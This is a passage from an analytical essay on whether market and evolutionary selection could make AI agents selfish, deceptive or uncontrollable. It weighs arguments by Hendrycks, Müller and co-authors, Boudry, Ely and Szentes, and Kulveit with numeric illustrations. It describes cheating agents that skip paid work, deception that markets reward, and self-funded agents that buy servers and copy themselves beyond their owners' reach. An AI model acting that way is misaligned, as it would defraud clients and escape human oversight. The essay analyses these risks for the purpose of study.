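His case for the first premise follows Lewontin's conditions. Companies adapt their agents to different tasks and set them different limits, so the agents vary. Companies also copy designs that work and drop those that don't. Competition then pushes each company to hand over more decisions, because those that hold back lose to those that don't. If an agent makes no mistakes for months, its overseers stop checking, and eventually they give it bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

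To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only tries to avoid getting caught. The second may obey the law nearly all the time, but it has an extra option whenever a crime would be profitable. He adds that such an agent might accept a fine smaller than its profit. A self-funded agent might accept even a large fine, because it can't lose more than its balance.

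Extra options help an agent only if its customers don't react to them. Suppose a finished job is worth $50 to a client and costs the agent $30 to do. Clients pay what they expect a job to be worth. Honest agents always do the work, while cheats take the money and skip the work one time in five. If half the agents are cheats and clients can't tell which, clients pay $45 per job.

| Average profit per job | Honest agent | Cheat |
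|---|---|---|
| Clients can tell them apart | $20 | $16 |
| Clients can't tell them apart | $15 | $21 |

Market selection favours cheating agents only while clients can't recognise them. Whether Hendrycks's second premise holds therefore depends on how much clients know, which differs between markets.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in two senses. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build smarter but less interpretable models is selfish whatever its motives, because people lose some control over those models. But Hendrycks also concludes that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about what the agents want. Evidence that a trait spreads at people's expense doesn't establish that agents with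 the trait lack this motivation.

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state their objection in the title of a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The token market fits that objection. Pilgrim and colleagues note that their agents' cheap, useless answers resemble the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. If harm can arise this way, training a model to be unselfish won't prevent it, and someone would have to change what the market pays for instead.

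### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels ask under what conditions AI could evolve. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They report that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in such environments, even among very simple programs.

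They think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario but hasn't reached it. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that its designers chose the programming tests, which determine which versions are used to produce new ones. The simulated markets also had such designers, but in a real market, prices come from many people's decisions, and nobody has to decide which traits the prices should reward.

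Müller and his co-authors don't consider breeding safe either. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which didn't affect whether people could control them, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system get around its controls. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks skill automatically brings a desire for power. It is weaker evidence that a capable system would be unable to escape control, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can send emails and make payments.

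The equation that explained the token market makes the disagreement more precise. Let i stand for intelligence and c for controllability. Selection changes average controllability by

Δc̄ = G_ci β_i + G_cc β_c

The first term is the side effect of selecting for intelligence, and the second is the direct effect of selecting for controllability. Müller and his co-authors expect G_ci to be negative. Boudry cites a commentator who found that newer models do better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But developers also select for good behaviour, so β_c is positive and the scores could rise even if G_ci is negative. If customers pay only for results, β_c is zero and nothing offsets a harmful side effect. We therefore can't tell what a market in agents would do from the scores of models that companies have carefully trained.

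### What the breeders can see

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of its circumstances. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent people direct it. Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but it has produced obedient animals because breeders wanted them. A fiercely competitive market could likewise favour docile AI if buyers want docility.

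In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger society if they reproduced without human supervision and competed freely.

Müller and his co-authors reply that nobody centrally controls the copying of AI. Anyone can modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and hobbyists, companies and criminals all select for different things. Boudry compares this to the many medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs without a common plan. He argues that having different breeders makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere.

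That argument works only if the breeders want different things. Shepherds and hunters wanted different dogs, but deployers who copy whichever agent earns most all use the same criterion. Boudry also says that many of the farmers' decisions were unconscious. In his paper with Friederich, domestication was reassuring because people with foresight chose the traits they wanted. Counting unconscious choices as breeding covers more cases, but those choices lack the foresight that made breeding seem safe.

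Boudry published a short version of his criticism as *Domesticated, Not Feral* (2026). In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people won't understand how complex AI systems work inside and will have to judge them by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts this but points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

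The comparison with dog breeding understates the difference in scale, because a breeder who missed a dog's bad temper had one dangerous dog, while a deployer can copy a missed flaw into every agent in an afternoon. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, if 10,000 agents each faced the same situation once, 30 might fail.

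Müller and his co-authors also argue that, as a precaution, governments should act on the worst case when some experts think society could collapse. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm, such as the deaths from coal smoke that more nuclear power would have prevented. He nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

| | Hendrycks | Müller and co-authors | Boudry |
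|---|---|---|---|
| Does dangerous selection already affect AI? | Yes, through competition between companies | Not yet, but soon | No, people still choose |
| Does human selection keep AI controllable? | Not under strong competition | Not reliably | Yes, so far |
| What if AI reproduces unsupervised? | People lose control of what AI becomes | AI could dominate or replace people | A long contest, as with computer viruses |

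For the last row, Boudry relies on the fact that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that early humans were one exception, because they hunted several large species to extinction, but he expects domesticated AI to help people fight feral AI.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models the worry mathematically. In its model economy, people choose which machines to buy, and nobody wants a bad result. Hardware and a fixed supply of electricity produce output, which can become either consumer goods or new hardware. Each machine runs on an AI with a number h, and puts its first h units of output into new hardware and the rest into consumer goods.

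New machines inherit the software of the machine that built them, but small errors sometimes change h. If a variant makes 1.1 new machines per period while the others make one each, its descendants multiply faster, though consumers get less from each of them. This is what Ely and Szentes mean by an AI that promotes its own kind, and a small error in h can produce it without any plan or desire on the AI's part.

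To see where this could lead, suppose one unit of electricity and H units of hardware produce 4H / (H + 1) units of output. The hardware wears out each period, so the economy must replace H units before anyone can consume anything.

| | Best for consumers | Self-promoting machines everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Needed to replace hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Left for people | 1 | 0 |

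Total output is 50 percent higher in the second column, so someone who looked only at production would think the economy was doing well.

Prices can stop selection from favoring machines that make too much hardware and too few consumer goods if buyers know exactly what software each machine contains. Such machines then sell for less, so firms use fewer of them and the variant dies out. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers' signal of a machine's performance is even slightly noisy, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

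The reason lies in very small errors. Suppose a variant puts a little extra output, ε, into hardware. Its advantage in reproduction is proportional to ε, but the penalty from market prices shrinks faster as ε gets smaller. As a simplified illustration, let the variant's net growth advantage per generation be

ε − kε²

where a larger k means better monitoring. With k = 100, any variant with ε below 0.01 spreads. With k = 10,000, the limit falls to 0.0001, but smaller errors still get through.

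Better monitoring also slows the spread, even if it doesn't change the final result. In this illustration, the fastest-growing variant has an advantage of 1/(4k) per generation, so it would take about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 to 50 percent of all machines with k = 100, and about 180,000 with k = 10,000. An owner who checked and corrected the software occasionally would have plenty of time to stop the spread.

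The model isolates what prices can do when software controls production and passes itself on. It doesn't predict that an actual economy will stop feeding people. It matters to the dispute because it shows that human buyers aren't enough to make selection safe. Firms in the model choose machines freely, as Boudry's breeders do, but they choose for profit and can't see small differences between machines. A deployer who copies profitable agents is in much the same position, and might not notice an agent that spends slightly more on copies of itself and slightly less on its customers.

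### What changes when the agent has the money

Boudry's second argument is about deception. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes benefits from fooling birds, because moths with better imitations leave more offspring. Boudry says a deployed language model doesn't benefit from deception in this way, since its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. On this account, a model that seems to deceive is continuing the kind of story found in its training data.

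This is true of an ordinary chatbot but not of an agent that survives on what it earns. If a prompt leads an agent to lie to clients, the lies earn money, and richer agents are copied more, then the prompt's future depends on deception. The agent may have no more intention than the moth, but by Boudry's own definition this dependence is enough of an interest to call the behaviour deceptive.

He also says that a desire for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed it in. That may be right for a new and coherent drive, but spreading a behaviour the model already knows takes much less time. If a prompt leaves 1 + s times as many copies per generation as its rivals, its odds, meaning its share of the population divided by everyone else's share, multiply by 1 + s each time. Going from 1 to 99 percent then takes

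ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

generations. This is about 96 if the prompt leaves 10 percent more copies and 23 if it leaves 50 percent more. As for programming a drive in directly, OpenLife's researchers needed only to change a few lines of the prompt to tell their agents that they were alive.

Whether self-funded agents still have breeders depends on who can choose and what they can see. A deployer who keeps the key is a breeder in Boudry's full sense. Once the deployer gives up control, this kind of selection ends, even if the agent never copies itself.

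Customers still influence which agents get copied, but only by choosing a service, just as someone who buys milk affects which cows a farmer breeds without knowing anything about the cows. The farmer normally does know them, and refuses to breed from a dangerous animal however much milk it gives. When an agent decides for itself when to fund a copy, as Automaton's design allows, nobody is in the farmer's position to refuse to copy a dangerous agent.

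Token buyers act even less like breeders. On Spore.fun, people who bought a token to resell it also helped its agent reproduce. They chose tokens they expected other buyers to want, so their purchases could spread a trait that none of them liked. Boudry could reply that the harm still comes from people seeking profit, but while that may settle whom to blame, it doesn't make the agents safer.

Suppliers have the most remaining power over these agents. As long as agents rent their models, selection can change only their prompts, tools and memories, within the limits of what the model will do. Boudry's account of domestication fits the rented model well, since its developer trains it to be cooperative. It fits less well if deployers can switch to whichever model refuses least, or run a published model themselves. A company that rents servers to anonymous wallets can see even less of what it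 is helping to keep running than a model developer can.

These differences make it hard to choose simply between "breeder" and "ecosystem." Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers instead assess whether a system can create new instances, keep heritable changes, generate variation, face selection, and reach outside resources. They count market performance as a source of selection and want developers to record which agents descend from which. One of their proposed limits would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. This would rule out Automaton and any other agent that buys its own servers, even if it has never copied itself.

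### When the choosers are under pressure too

Even people who can still refuse a harmful agent may lose out by doing so. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, people lose this leverage, even if no AI system rebels. Companies and states that keep humans in charge out of principle may fall behind, and those that get ahead can use their wealth to shape politics and culture.

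Breeders may still make every decision, but competition determines which breeders stay in business. This challenges Boudry's argument at a different point from Hendrycks's argument about selfish agents. *Instrumental succession* similarly suggests that AI could outgrow human control just by continuing on a course that people set while pursuing their own practical aims. *The sterile society* describes how people competing on a measurable proxy for success can eliminate variety they later need.

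The strength of this pressure depends on how much profit deployers give up by being careful. Suppose careful deployers hold 90 percent of the money behind a group of agents and earn 10 percent a year, and everyone reinvests all profits.

| Annual return of careless deployers | Careful deployers' share after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 15% | 79% |
| 40% | 7% |

A modest cost leaves careful owners in the majority for decades, which gives legislators time to act.

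Another objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep their influence without working, through votes, taxes and ownership. A shareholder in a company run by AI still receives dividends and can spend them on what people want. Loyal AI advisers might help owners and voters notice when an institution has stopped serving them. However, ownership gives people influence only over agents that have owners. A self-funded agent whose deployer has left pays no dividends, and when it buys from other agents, its spending adds to demand just as a person's does.
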